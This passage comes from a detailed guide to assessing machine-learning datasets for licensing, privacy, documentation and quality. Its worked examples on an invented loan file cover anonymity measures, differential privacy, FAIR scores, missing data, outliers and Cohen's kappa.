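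- The permissive-washing audit of February 2026 took 1,015 datasets labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD and looked for the documents those licences require. The full licence text was missing from 96.5%, and only 2.3% had both the text and a copyright notice.
- The July 2026 audit, *Don't Trust the Label*, followed 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application. In 62.3% of them, at least one item had no declared licence. Share-alike terms survived from dataset to application in only 4.7% of the chains that began with them.

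The 62.3% is a share of chains, so it shows how exposed applications are, not how many datasets lack a licence. All the chains come from 3,120 datasets, and a few popular ones appear repeatedly. The most prolific tenth of unlicensed datasets produced 89.5% of the cases in which an unlicensed dataset led to a licensed model. A changed label is not always a breach. A developer may put a permissive licence on new code while keeping the model's own terms alongside it, and courts have not settled when a model counts as an adaptation of its training data.

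A missing licence file is probably the least serious of these faults. A creator who chose the MIT label is unlikely to sue someone for relying on it, and can quickly add the file. A licence from someone who never held the rights is much worse, and no check of labels or files will reveal it. The assessor has to trace the data back to the first source and save a dated copy of the terms found there. This may be impossible for a model that someone else trained, since only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data.

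### What consent and data-protection law cover

A copyright licence does not cover the privacy rights of the people described in the data. A hospital could license its patient records to a developer under clear terms and still have no right to share them.

In the EU and the UK, data-protection law (the GDPR and its British counterpart) requires a lawful basis for each use of personal data. Consent is one, but a lender might instead rely on its contract with the borrower or on its legitimate interests. The law also restricts reuse for new purposes and limits how much data an organisation may hold and for how long. The invented lender collected its data to decide on applications and to service loans. A lawyer would need to judge whether training a model is compatible with those purposes, and will need the privacy notice that borrowers saw when their data was collected. Borrowers from different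 years may have seen different notices, in which case some rows may be usable and others not.

The UK government tells departments to document the legal basis for both training and inference (running the finished model), and to check that it fits the purpose the data was originally collected for. It also recommends a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of risks such as re-identification and discrimination and of the measures taken against them. The government's own AI incubator said that inconsistent readings of the GDPR across the public sector were a major obstacle. An assessor should therefore record who made the legal decision and why, because an entry that says only "GDPR: yes" will not persuade another department.

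The EU may change these rules. According to Freshfields, a law firm, a package of amendments on data and cybersecurity was still under negotiation in mid-2026, with agreement expected in the first half of 2027. Until then the existing law applies.

### Whether anyone could identify the people

Removing names is rarely enough to protect privacy, because someone who knows a neighbour's age and district may be able to pick out that neighbour's row. Columns that an outsider could know and combine to identify someone are called quasi-identifiers, and the column that the person would want kept private is called the sensitive column. Three common privacy measures group rows that have the same quasi-identifier values.

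- A table has *k-anonymity* if every group contains at least *k* rows.
- It has *l-diversity*, in the simplest version, if every group contains at least *l* different values of the sensitive column.
- It has *t-closeness* if the distribution of sensitive values in every group is within a distance *t* of their distribution in the whole table.

Higher values of *k* and *l* mean better protection, and so do lower values of *t*. Here are six rows from the invented loan file, with an age band and a district added as quasi-identifiers:

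| Row | Age | District | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–29 | North | Repaid |
| 2 | 20–29 | North | Defaulted |
| 3 | 30–39 | South | Repaid |
| 4 | 30–39 | South | Defaulted |
| 5 | 40–49 | South | Defaulted |
| 6 | 40–49 | South | Defaulted |

Each of the three groups has two rows, so *k* is 2. A 45-year-old borrower from the South could be row 5 or row 6, but both defaulted. That group has only one outcome, so *l* is 1, and anyone who knows that the borrower is in the table learns of the default.

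With only two outcomes, the distance for *t* is the difference in default rates. The default rate is 4/6 in the whole extract, 1/2 in each of the first two groups and 1 in the last. The largest difference is 1/3, so *t* is about 0.33. If the lender published these groups unchanged within its full file, where 10% of loans defaulted, the largest difference would be 0.9. An extract that over-represents defaulters can therefore look safer than it is.

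The lender could merge the two southern groups into one age band of 30–49. This would make *l* 2 and lower *t* to about 0.17, while *k* would stay at 2 because of the northern group. Three of the four people in the merged group defaulted, so an outsider could still guess correctly 75% of the time. *l* doesn't reflect this risk because it counts the different values in a group, not how common each one is. The merger also removes some detail about age from the model's data, and reducing *t* further would remove more detail. At *t* = 0, every group would have the same default rate, so age and district would not help the model predict default.

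All three measures depend on choosing the right quasi-identifiers. If the assessor leaves out occupation, and the only vet in the district took out a loan, the calculated *k* will be too high. The measures also count rows rather than people, so duplicates can distort them. If row 6 were a copy of row 5, as one of the file's 200 duplicates, that group would contain two rows but describe only one borrower. The assessor should remove copies before calculating *k*, or repeat the calculation after the quality check.

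Another weakness is that several rows about one person may together form a recognisable history. The 2024 AIDRIN program used a score by Vatsalan and colleagues that accounts for such sequences and for correlations between columns. The score models transitions between values to estimate how easily someone could re-identify a record. None of these measures works well on free text, where a single sentence may identify somebody without any table of quasi-identifiers.

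### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a guarantee about a procedure that uses data, such as publishing a statistic or training a model. The procedure must include some randomness. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ only in one person's data, let *M* be the procedure, and let *S* be any set of possible results. The procedure is ε-differentially private if

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

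for every such pair and every *S*. No result becomes much more likely because a particular person took part, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection.

Suppose the lender wants to publish its number of defaults, which is 1,000 in the invented file. If each borrower has only one row, removing a borrower changes the count by at most 1, and the lender can add random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, the published figure will be off by 10 on average, which is small compared with 1,000 but more than three times the count for a branch with three defaults. This noise ensures that one borrower's presence makes no published figure more than about 10.5% likelier. If a borrower could have up to five rows, the same guarantee would need five times as much noise. The ε values of repeated releases also add up, so publishing ten figures at ε = 0.1 gives a combined ε of 1.

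To train a model with differential privacy, developers limit how much any one example can change the model at each step and add noise to the changes. AIDRIN lists differential privacy among its metrics, but ε describes a procedure, so an ordinary file has no ε value. An assessor who sees one should ask which procedure it describes and whether the protection covers all of a person's data or only one row.

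Even with a small ε, the raw file remains as sensitive as before. A model may still learn that people in a certain occupation often default, and a lender could apply that pattern to someone who was never in the data. The guarantee also doesn't establish that the lender had permission to train on the data.

### Membership inference

A trained model can reveal who was in its training set, because models often fit the examples they have seen more closely than new ones. In a membership inference test, the assessor takes rows from the training set and comparable rows the model has never seen, and measures the model's error on each. The assessor then uses the error alone to guess which rows were in the training set, choosing those below some threshold.

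Suppose the lender tests 1,000 training rows and 1,000 other rows, and the test flags 600 of the training rows and 400 of the others as training data. It correctly classifies 600 rows of each kind, so its accuracy is 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. This average may hide serious exposure. If the test could identify ten unusual borrowers with near certainty but did no better than chance on everyone else, its accuracy would be barely above 50%. The assessor should also report how many training rows the test correctly flags when it is set to flag very few of the others.

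Differential privacy limits this attack. If a model is trained with a privacy parameter of ε, the share of members that any test catches is at most exp(ε) times the test's false-alarm rate. At ε = 0.1 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, a test can catch at most about 1.1% of members. At ε = 8 the factor is nearly 3,000, so the limit at the same false-alarm rate exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing, although a particular attack may still fail.

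Hiniduma and colleagues prefer a re-identification score, which needs only the data, to scores tied to one model. They are right that it is useful earlier, but the two kinds of score measure different risks. A lender that keeps its data private and gives outsiders access only to the model should worry more about membership inference, in which an attacker uses the model to work out whether a person's record was in the training data. Testing for this requires a trial model, and a good result applies only to that model and that attack. It also doesn't show whether the model can reproduce private text.

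### Who has access

The UK government's guidelines recommend encrypting data in storage and in transit, logging access and changes, and using role-based access control, in which a person's job determines which data they can open. A data platform at the environment department, DEFRA, can restrict access to individual columns as well as tables. The lender could use column restrictions to let its modelling team see income and outcome but not names and addresses.

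A policy sets out what access people should have, and the log records the access that took place. If the policy authorises six accounts and the log shows that 14 opened the file, the assessor needs to find out how the other eight got in. The assessor should separately check who can edit the training data, because they could also tamper with it. The log won't record access to copies, such as an extract on a laptop or a backup with a contractor. One question on the government's checklist is whether rights, redactions and sensitivity markings stay attached to content extracted from documents, and the same question applies to any copied table.

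Sometimes the data don't need to move. The NHS suggested federated learning, which trains a model across several organisations' datasets without bringing the patient records together. This reduces the number of copies of the records, but the resulting model may still reveal whether a particular patient's record was in the training data.

### What the owner must keep or delete

Good practice on reproducibility can conflict with data-protection law. One item on the government's checklist is that the team can reconstruct its training datasets exactly. But data-protection law limits how long an organisation may keep personal data and gives people a right to erasure in some circumstances. If a borrower's erasure request succeeds, the lender should no longer be able to reconstruct that borrower's row.

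A sensible compromise is to keep the code, the version history and a log of how many rows the lender deleted, when and on what grounds, but not the rows themselves. The lender can then explain why a rebuilt dataset differs from the original. Deleting a row from the file does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it, so the log should also list the models trained on each version. Retraining without the deleted rows may be cheap for a loan model, but it is very expensive for a large language model.

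Copyrighted material needs a similar record. The court in *Bartz* objected to keeping pirated copies as well as acquiring them, so developers have reason to check what they still store even after training ends.

### The EU AI Act's data duties

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act covers data for high-risk AI systems. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires governance practices that address, among other things:

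- the origin of the data and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection;
- preparation steps such as labelling, cleaning and aggregation;
- assumptions about what the data measure;
- whether enough suitable data are available;
- possible biases, and measures against them;
- gaps that prevent compliance, and how to address them.

The data for training, validation and testing must also suit the system's purpose. They must be relevant and representative enough, and developers must keep errors and gaps out of them "to the best extent possible". The Commission's plain-language summary on the same page omits that qualification and says the data must be free of errors, a standard almost no real dataset could meet. Only the article is binding, and it gives no numerical threshold.

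These duties do not apply yet. An amendment, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety law. The National Law Review lists credit assessment as an Annex III use, so the first date would apply to the invented lender if it operated in the EU. A private lender that puts its system into service before that date falls under the Act's high-risk rules only if it later changes the design significantly. The assessor should therefore record the date of first use and every later design change. The amendment also sets conditions for using sensitive data to detect bias, including that the data be deleted once the bias is corrected.

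Developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, have a separate duty to publish a summary of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the official template, which covers the developer and model, the sources of data (public and private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data), and how the developer handled copyright opt-outs and illegal content. The duty began on 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The EU's AI Office has had the power to check compliance since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*.

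Blankvoort and colleagues found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. Enforcement had not yet begun, so this is weak evidence about compliance now. Even a complete summary would be of limited help to someone building on the model, because the Act prioritizes broad coverage over technical detail. The summary may show that a developer scraped the web, but it won't establish that the developer had permission for each page.

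### What to record

For the invented loan file, again supposing that the lender operates in the EU, the governance record might look like this:

| Item | How to establish it | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Document | Lender's own application forms; no purchased columns |
| Original purpose | Document | Deciding on applications and servicing loans |
| Permission to train | Document and lawyer | Privacy notices collected; legal decision pending |
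| Identification | Computation | *k* = 2 and *l* = 1 in a six-row extract; full file to follow after removal of copies |
| Membership inference | Computation on a trained model | Waiting for the trial model |
| Access | Document and log | Six authorised accounts; eight others unexplained |
| Retention | Document and lawyer | Deletion date and erasure procedure needed |
| AI Act | Lawyer | High-risk; duties from 2 December 2027; date of first use to be recorded |

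Each entry should also have a date, a link to the evidence and the name of the person responsible. The pending legal decision is a reason to hold off training any model. The membership test need not delay training, because it requires a trial model, but the lender should run it before anyone outside the team can use the model.

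## Checking documentation and metadata (understandability)

Once the lender knows whether it may use its loan file, the assessor has to find out what the file contains. The assessor is often unfamiliar with the data, as are nearly all later users. The assessor therefore checks whether such a person could use the data correctly from the documentation alone.

At a minimum, people using a dataset need to know what each column means and its unit, how the collectors obtained the values and which cases they left out, what has changed since then, which version of the file they have, and which faults the owner knows about.

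Units cause trouble even when the collectors recorded them. *Using a units ontology to annotate pre-existing metadata* (Porter, O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) gives six spellings of grams per square metre, including "g/m2", "gm-2" and "gramPerMeterSquared". A program may treat these as six different units. In the loan file, a stranger would need to know whether income is monthly or annual, before or after tax, and for the borrower or the whole household. If the model learned from annual incomes and an applicant enters a monthly one, their income will appear to be a twelfth of what it is.

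Exclusions are harder to spot because the missing cases are not in the data. The loan file contains only applicants who received loans, but the lender wants to use the model on everyone who applies. Weigel and colleagues ask publishers to document what they excluded and why. They have a separate criterion for decisions that people made by hand while preparing the data, which no script would record.

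Documentation can also go out of date. Panta and colleagues describe one GlueX detector whose published precision figures predate an upgrade. Publications rarely state which runs and software versions such figures apply to, so a physicist who finds a plausible figure may be unable to tell whether it applies to the data.

### An undocumented zero

Suppose that no borrower in the invented loan file truly had zero income, and that 40 of the 400 borrowers falsely recorded as having zero income defaulted, the same 10% rate as in the whole file. A model that uses only income to predict default could learn that people with no income repay as reliably as everyone else. It would then estimate a default risk of about 10% for an unemployed applicant who truthfully enters zero. Testing would not expose the mistake, because the test set contains the same false zeros.

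One entry in a data dictionary, which lists each column with its meaning, unit and codes, would settle what the zeros mean:

> **income**: gross annual income in pounds, as stated by the applicant. A blank means the question was not on the form. A 0 recorded before March 2019 means the applicant did not answer, and a 0 recorded since then means the applicant had no income.

This entry helps only if each row also has the application date. Without that date, the lender would know that some zeros are false but not which ones.

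Software that guesses which values are missing can make the opposite mistake and treat real values as missing. HDF5, a file format for scientific data, marks missing values with a chosen number, which is zero by default. According to AIDRIN's *Web Application Usage*, if a file declares no other marker, AIDRIN logs a warning that zero may be a real measurement, then treats the zeros as missing. That would be right for the lender's false zeros, but in a rainfall record it would treat every dry day as missing.

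### The FAIR principles

The best-known standard for documentation is the set of FAIR principles. They have 15 sub-principles in four groups:

- *Findable* data have a permanent, globally unique identifier and rich metadata that include it, and they appear in a searchable catalogue.
- *Accessible* data are available by that identifier through a standard, open protocol, with a login where necessary. The metadata stay available even after the data are gone.
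- *Interoperable* data use a shared formal language and shared vocabularies, and refer explicitly to related data.
- *Reusable* data come with a detailed description, a clear licence and a detailed provenance, and they follow the standards of their field.

Hospital records behind a login can count as accessible under the FAIR principles if the conditions of access are clear. None of the 15 principles mentions units, exclusions or known faults by name. An assessor could interpret "rich metadata" or "detailed provenance" as requiring all of these, but a less demanding assessor could pass the loan file without asking about the zeros.

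The principles also have no scale, so anyone who wants a score has to invent one. Some assessors give a verdict on each sub-principle. Others run software that counts how many tests the metadata passes. FAIRsFAIR, a European project, defined 17 metrics for this purpose. OSTrails' *FAIR Testing Interoperability Framework* reports more than 30 assessment tools and warns that a pass in one may not mean the same in another. *A comprehensive comparison of automated FAIRness evaluation tools* (2022) tested three tools on three public datasets and found that the results differed significantly. A FAIR score is therefore hard to interpret without the name and version of the tool.

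Some of the tests are also very easy to pass. FAIRsharing's *FAIR metrics co-creation* describes a test that metadata pass if they contain at least one keyword, even a keyword as general as "data".

### Counting keys

The original FAIR check in AIDRIN shows how such a score works. It reads metadata in DCAT, a format for describing datasets in catalogues, where a record consists of keys such as `title` and `license`, each with a value. As Hiniduma and colleagues describe it, the program makes 18 checks for keys:

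| Principle | Checks | Examples of keys |
|---|---|---|
| Findable | 6 | `identifier`, `title`, `keyword`, `theme` |
| Accessible | 5 | `downloadURL`, `accessLevel`, `publisher` |
| Interoperable | 3 | `format`, `conformsTo`, `references` |
| Reusable | 4 | `license`, `programCode`, `bureauCode` |

The score is the share of checks that succeed, so a record that passes 14 scores 14/18, or 78%. (The paper's own list of keys gives six for reusability rather than four, and `format` appears under three of the principles, so the exact total depends on how one counts.)

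All the checks have equal weight, so leaving out the theme lowers the score as much as leaving out the licence. A more serious problem is that the program checks only that a key is present, not what it contains. If the lender writes "to be confirmed" under `license`, it gets the same point as a publisher with a real licence. The provenance check is also weak. It looks for `programCode` and `bureauCode`, which identify a US federal programme and agency. These codes may show which office was responsible for the data, but not what that office did to the data, and a private lender has no such codes.

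Panta and colleagues confirmed this by reading the source code of version 1.0, from August 2025. The code checked for the expected field names but did not validate the licence or test whether the identifier resolved.

AIDRIN's *CLI Usage* now lists several more supported metadata formats, and the DCAT check has grown to 26 items. An example record in the documentation passes 20 of them, or 77%. It meets every accessibility item but only two of the six for interoperability, because it lacks the language, the period covered, related references and the standard it follows. That list of missing items is much more useful to a publisher than the percentage. A separate new check audits the units of each column and produces a file that the owner can correct and test again. This comes closer to what someone unfamiliar with the data needs. But the FAIR check still covers only completeness and structure,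 and the program does not verify that the metadata are true.

A stricter program could compare the licence with a list of known licences and follow the link to its text. It would catch an entry such as "to be confirmed", but not a real licence from someone with no right to grant it, as with Books3.

Publishers may also try to raise the score rather than improve the resource, which the FAIR Cookbook's *FAIRshake tool* warns against as "hacking the FAIR metrics". Even publishers acting in good faith can raise a score without documenting everything users need to know. Tesseract Academy, a consultancy, took a climate dataset from the Andes from 0% to 100% on its own scale of AI-readiness by adding a checksum, a description of the variables, a sample count, a provenance record and a subject term. It derived all of these from the dataset file. The additions are useful, but the file alone might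 well not show whether the collectors had moved a weather station or discarded a bad month of data.

I would therefore add a cruder test, in which a colleague from another team uses the documentation to answer ten questions, such as what a zero in the income column means and whether the file includes refused applicants. The wrong answers show what the lender needs to rewrite.

### Datasheets, labels, reports and Croissant

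Several groups have proposed standard forms for documenting a dataset, and these differ mainly in their intended reader.

| Form | Main reader | Content | Machine-readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Someone deciding whether to use the data | Why and how the creators collected the data, what they contain, recommended uses, maintenance | No; the creators answer a questionnaire in prose |
| Dataset Nutrition Label | Someone comparing datasets before building a model | Provenance, statistics for each variable, plots of pairs of variables | Partly; software computes it, but for display to people |
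| Data Readiness Report | Colleagues working on the same data | Quality measures, repairs, who changed what and when | Partly; software generates most of it as a document |
| Croissant | Programs that find and load data | Structured metadata; since version 1.1 also provenance and terms of use | Yes |

The first three rows draw on a comparison by Afzal and colleagues, who proposed the Data Readiness Report. In their comparison, only that report records repairs and the sequence of operations. This is not surprising, since they chose the rows, but the difference is real. A new analyst could learn from the report that somebody replaced 400 zeros last Tuesday. The datasheet is stronger on what no program can compute, such as why the lender collected incomes.

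Croissant is a metadata standard from MLCommons, an industry consortium. More than 400,000 datasets have Croissant metadata, according to the Open Data Institute, and common machine learning tools can load them directly. This figure measures how widely the format is used, but not how many of the records contain what a new user would need beyond the basics. The Open Data Institute, which co-wrote version 1.1, says the update adds usage policies that software could enforce and links to the vocabularies of particular fields.

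Good documentation is more useful when it is machine-readable, but changing the format doesn't fill in missing information. Porter and colleagues could link variant spellings of a unit to one definition because somebody had recorded the unit. The lender should start with a data dictionary and a short datasheet. Adding Croissant metadata is worthwhile if other people's software will load the file.

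### Provenance records

A provenance record should give the version of the software that made each change to the data, and a content hash, which is a short code computed from the file. If anyone alters the file, the hash will almost certainly change, so users can check that they have the version the documentation describes. W3C PROV, a web standard, represents such records as links between data, the processes that changed them, and the people or programs responsible.

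For the loan file, one entry might read, "4 May, script `dedupe` version 1.2, removed 200 exact copies, 9,800 rows remain, run by the data team", followed by the hashes of the old and new files. Without this entry, someone who later finds 9,800 rows where an older report lists 10,000 can't tell whether the lender removed duplicates or lost 200 customers.

The record is easiest to write while the processing runs. At GlueX, the programs that submit jobs already have the input runs, software versions and calibration settings. Panta and colleagues recommend saving these with the output, and consider the choice of format less important than capturing the information. That seems right to me, since a plain text log written at the time is better than a well-structured PROV file reconstructed from memory two years later.

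### Documentation in practice

GlueX is a well-run experiment with a great deal of metadata, but Panta and colleagues judged that it fully met none of the 15 FAIR sub-principles, partly met five and did not meet ten. Databases record the beam energy and detector settings of each run, but the data files have no permanent identifiers, so metadata records cannot identify the data they describe. Physicists find files by knowing how the directories are laid out.

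At least four of the ten failures result from the lack of identifiers and a catalogue, and Panta and colleagues propose a single laboratory-wide catalogue to address all four. The verdicts are their own judgement of one experiment. Despite the failures, members of the collaboration can analyse the data with expert guidance, but an outsider or a program working alone would struggle.

Public data have similar problems on a larger scale. The UK government's *National Data Library* (2026) puts the funding for a planned service to share public-sector data at over £100 million. The Open Data Institute's *Prototyping an AI-ready National Data Library* describes NDL-Lite, a small version the institute built from six government sources to see how such a library might work. *UK public data 'not yet usable' for AI* (Horton, 2026) reports that NDL-Lite holds more than 100,000 datasets, but *Why AI agents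 are ignoring government data* (Simperl) reports over 100,000 files, totalling 38 GB. Since one dataset can have many files, the number of datasets may be much smaller.

Horton describes several datasets labelled "crime" that contained different local statistics and followed no shared standard, so nobody could combine them. One Home Office dataset dated from 2018, and the newer version was not available through the statistics office's API. When official data were hard to access or interpret, AI systems used news articles and commercial databases instead.

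These cases show that the faults exist, but not how common they are. They include poor access as well as poor labels, so better documentation would fix only some of them. The institute has an interest in the result because it promotes its own framework for AI-ready data, but anyone can check whether two datasets called "crime" measure the same thing.

### Does better documentation improve models?

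The UK cases concern reuse, meaning whether people and programs can find the data, understand them and choose them over something worse. There is less evidence on whether documentation leads to more accurate models. Weigel et al. surveyed colleagues who develop machine learning applications and concluded that improving a model substantially often depends on detailed knowledge of where the data came from. The survey collected opinions, with ten usable responses, and did not compare models trained with and without the documentation.

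A proper test would give the same data to several teams, provide full documentation to half of them at random, and compare their models on a test set with verified values. Verification is essential because if the lender ran this experiment with its false zeros still in the test set, the teams that knew about them might not score any higher for handling them correctly.

Even without such a test, there is reason to think documentation could help, since the dictionary entry for income would change what a team does with 400 rows. But documentation helps only if someone reads it and acts on it, and documenting a faulty sensor does not correct its readings. The benefit is probably also smaller for people who already know the data, such as the team that studied sinkholes by the Dead Sea. A lender whose analysts designed the application form may likewise gain little until those analysts leave.

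## Measuring errors in values and labels (quality)

The assessor can learn from a data dictionary what a zero in the income column means, but not how many recorded incomes are wrong. A program can count blank cells and repeated rows from the file alone. The assessor needs evidence from outside the file to find wrong values and labels, such as payslips or a second person's judgement, and this costs more. Quality reports therefore tend to cover duplicates well and labels badly, although wrong labels usually harm a model more.

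### Completeness

The completeness of a column is the share of its required values that are present:

completeness = 1 − (missing values ÷ required values)

In the invented loan file, 600 of the 10,000 incomes are blank, so completeness is 94% if only blanks count as missing. The 400 false zeros are also missing values, so the true figure is 90%. Without a data dictionary to identify the false zeros, the assessor can look for a value that occurs suspiciously often, such as 0, 999 or 1 January 1900, and compare it with other columns. If a borrower has a salaried job and an income of zero, the zero is probably false.

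The opposite mistake is to count a legitimate blank as a missing value. In a popular dataset of house sales in Ames, Iowa, the year the garage was built is blank for houses without a garage. *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance on Tabular Data* (Mohammed, Budach and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes these blanks from missing values because they carry information about the house.

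Averaging completeness over columns can hide a fault in one of them. If the loan file had 20 columns and only income had gaps, at 90% complete, the file's average completeness would be 99.5%. An average can also make a file look more usable than it is. If each of 20 columns were 95% complete and the gaps fell independently, only about 36% of the rows (0.95²⁰) would have no gaps. The assessor should report completeness for each column and the share of complete rows.

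### Why values go missing

It also matters whether the borrowers with missing incomes differ from the others. Statisticians distinguish three patterns of missing data, which *A Benchmark for Data Imputation Methods* (Jäger, Allhorn and Bießmann, 2021) illustrates with a column of people's heights.

- Values are *missing completely at random* if the gaps have nothing to do with any value in the data. A faulty scanner that ruins the occasional form would produce this pattern.
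- Values are *missing at random*, despite the name, if the gaps depend on another column. In the example, only men's heights are missing. In the loan file, one branch might have used a form without the income question.
- Values are *missing not at random* if the gaps depend on the missing value itself. In the example, only small heights are missing. Borrowers with low incomes might likewise prefer not to state them.

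Suppose the 9,000 known incomes average £32,000 and the 1,000 missing ones average £18,000, because low earners skipped the question. The true average is then £30,600. If the lender fills every gap with the known average, the file's average stays at £32,000, and the people who skipped the question look £14,000 richer on average than they are. If the gaps had been completely random, the missing incomes would also have averaged about £32,000, and filling them this way would have left the average roughly right.

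The assessor can sometimes rule out the first pattern. If borrowers with missing incomes default much more often than the rest, the gaps are not completely random. But no calculation on the file can distinguish the second pattern from the third, because the evidence is in the missing values. The lender would have to ask a sample of the borrowers with missing incomes what they earn.

Filling gaps with estimates is called imputation, and the usual way of scoring it is misleading. If the missing incomes are £20,000 and £40,000 equally often, filling in £30,000 every time gives a root mean square error of £10,000. Picking one of the two values at random scores worse, at about £14,100, even though it preserves the spread of incomes that the constant removes. *Structured missingness in biomedical research* warns of the same effect in medical data, and *Do we Need Dozens of Methods for Real World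 Missing Value Imputation?* (2025) avoids such error scores when comparing methods.

*Mission imputable* compares methods of filling in missing values in clinical data by their mean absolute error, with between 5% and 90% of values missing. MICE, which predicts each column from the others in turn, had the lowest error for numerical data when less than a quarter of values were missing. Beyond about 30%, SoftImpute, which fits a few underlying patterns to the whole table, had a lower error than MICE. So a lender that chose its method when few values were missing should compare methods again if missing values become common.

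### Duplication

Duplication is one minus the share of unique rows. For the loan file, it is 1 − 9,800/10,000, or 2%. Some programs count differently. Hiniduma and colleagues describe a rule that scores every entry that occurs more than once as 0. That rule would mark both the 200 originals and their 200 copies, giving 4% for the same file. Anyone comparing two reports needs to know which rule each one used.

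The result also depends on which columns the program compares. If it includes a serial number that is unique to each row, it finds no duplicates, even if staff entered 200 loans twice. If it compares too few columns, it counts different people as duplicates. When Mohammed and colleagues reduced a bank's marketing data to job, marital status and age, married blue-collar workers made up about a quarter of the rows. Many of those rows were identical, but the bank had not necessarily recorded anyone twice.

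Near-duplicates differ slightly, often because of a typing error. Levenshtein distance counts the single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one string into another. The distance between "Jon Smith" and "John Smyth" is two. Soundex instead converts names into codes for their sound. "Smith", "Smyth" and "Schmidt" all become S530, so a match on names should only be a reason to check the date of birth and address.

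Programs that look for duplicates usually compare only rows that share a value, such as birth year, because a file of 10,000 rows has almost 50 million pairs. A program that matches on birth year will miss a duplicate in which the year was mistyped. A lender checking its loan records should also decide beforehand what counts as a duplicate, since one borrower with two loans is not an error.

### Outliers

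An outlier is a value far from most of the others. The interquartile rule flags every value in a column that is below *Q*₁ − *k*(*Q*₃ − *Q*₁) or above *Q*₃ + *k*(*Q*₃ − *Q*₁), where *Q*₁ and *Q*₃ are the column's lower and upper quartiles and *k* is usually 1.5. The outlier score is the share of flagged values.

If the quartiles of income are £22,000 and £42,000, the limits are −£8,000 and £72,000. The rule flags a surgeon's truthful report of £90,000 but none of the 400 false zeros. It would also flag about 70 values in an error-free, normally distributed column of 10,000, so a score above zero is not evidence of error.

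The local outlier factor uses several columns at once. It compares the density of the data around a row's nearest neighbours with the density around the row itself. A result near 1 is ordinary, and a much higher one suggests an outlier. A 19-year-old with an income of £70,000 passes the interquartile rule in both columns because neither value is extreme, but the combination is rare, so the local outlier factor may well detect it. The results depend on the number of neighbours and how the assessor scales the columns. The method could still miss the false zeros, because 400 rows with the same income may form a dense cluster.

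In their paper on the AIDRIN program, Hiniduma and colleagues prefer the interquartile rule, partly because it is "parameter-free", though this is not quite right because the user chooses *k*. With *k* = 3, the upper limit rises to £102,000 and the surgeon is no longer an outlier. The rule is good for a first look because it is easier to explain, but it can't replace a method that considers combinations.

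Neither method can distinguish an error from a rare but true case. In fraud detection or the diagnosis of rare diseases, the unusual cases are the ones the model has to learn. The lender should check the surgeon's form and keep the row if the form shows the same income. If the lender deletes every row with a high income, the model will have no training examples of such applicants when one applies.

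### Correctness, timeliness and uncertainty

Correctness is the share of values that are right, so measuring it requires the true values for at least a sample. The lender could compare 200 randomly chosen incomes with payslips, but must first decide how large a difference counts as wrong. If 10 were wrong, correctness would be 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 91% to 97%. For numbers, Mohammed and colleagues divide the average error by the average true value and subtract the result from one. If incomes averaged £32,000 and every entry were off by £1,600, this would also give 95%, although no entry would be exactly right.

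Errors in the meaning of codes are hard to find from the data alone, because a wrong code can affect an entire column while the completeness and outlier scores look fine. The German Credit dataset, which covers 1,000 loans from the 1970s, entered a public repository in 1994 and became a standard test for loan models. Mohammed and colleagues use a 2019 version in which Ulrike Grömping corrected inconsistencies in the coding table.

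A related fault is spelling one category in several ways. Mohammed and colleagues measure it as the smallest number of replacements that would make a column consistent, divided by the number of rows. In their example of ten city names, five need replacing ("NYC" with "New York", for instance), so the inconsistency is 0.5. Once the wrong spellings outnumber the right ones, replacing the right ones takes fewer changes, so the measured inconsistency falls even as the data get worse.

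Timeliness is the chance that a recorded value is still true. One common formula is exp(−*λt*), where *t* is the value's age and *λ* is the rate at which such values go out of date. If addresses changed at a rate of 0.2 a year, a three-year-old address would have a 55% chance of being current. The rate has to be estimated from data outside the file, for instance from customers the lender has contacted again.

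For the loan model, though, the correct income is the one the borrower had when applying, however old that figure is. Replacing it with today's income would cause leakage, since a borrower who lost their job after taking out the loan may have defaulted for that reason. Timeliness here depends on whether past applicants resemble present ones. The lender can examine this by testing the model on its most recent loans.

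Measurement uncertainty is the range within which the true value probably lies. An instrument's uncertainty can be estimated by calibrating it against a known standard. For a form, the lender could ask 50 applicants for their income twice, a week apart. If the root mean square difference between the two answers were £1,400, the random uncertainty of one answer would be £1,400/√2, or about £990. Repeating the question would not detect a shared bias, such as everyone rounding up in the same way both times.

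### Agreement between people who label

Suppose two employees separately read the files of 100 old loans and label each loan "repaid" or "defaulted". Each employee labels 50 loans "repaid" and 50 "defaulted", and they agree on 80 of the 100.

| | Second person: repaid | Second person: defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| First person: repaid | 40 | 10 |
| First person: defaulted | 10 | 40 |

Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa allows for that:

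*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, 0.8, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if both people kept using each label at the same rate but ignored the loan. If each person uses the two labels equally often, *p*ₑ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

The same 80 agreements can give a very different kappa when one label is rare. If each person labels 90 loans "repaid" and 10 "defaulted", and they agree on 80 repaid loans and no defaults, *p*ₑ is 0.82 and kappa is −0.11. The low score is reasonable, since they never agreed that a particular borrower had defaulted. But because kappa depends on how common each label is, one threshold will not suit every dataset. Kappa also measures whether people label consistently, not whether their labels are correct,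 so two people who follow the same mistaken instructions can reach a kappa of 1.

### Confident learning

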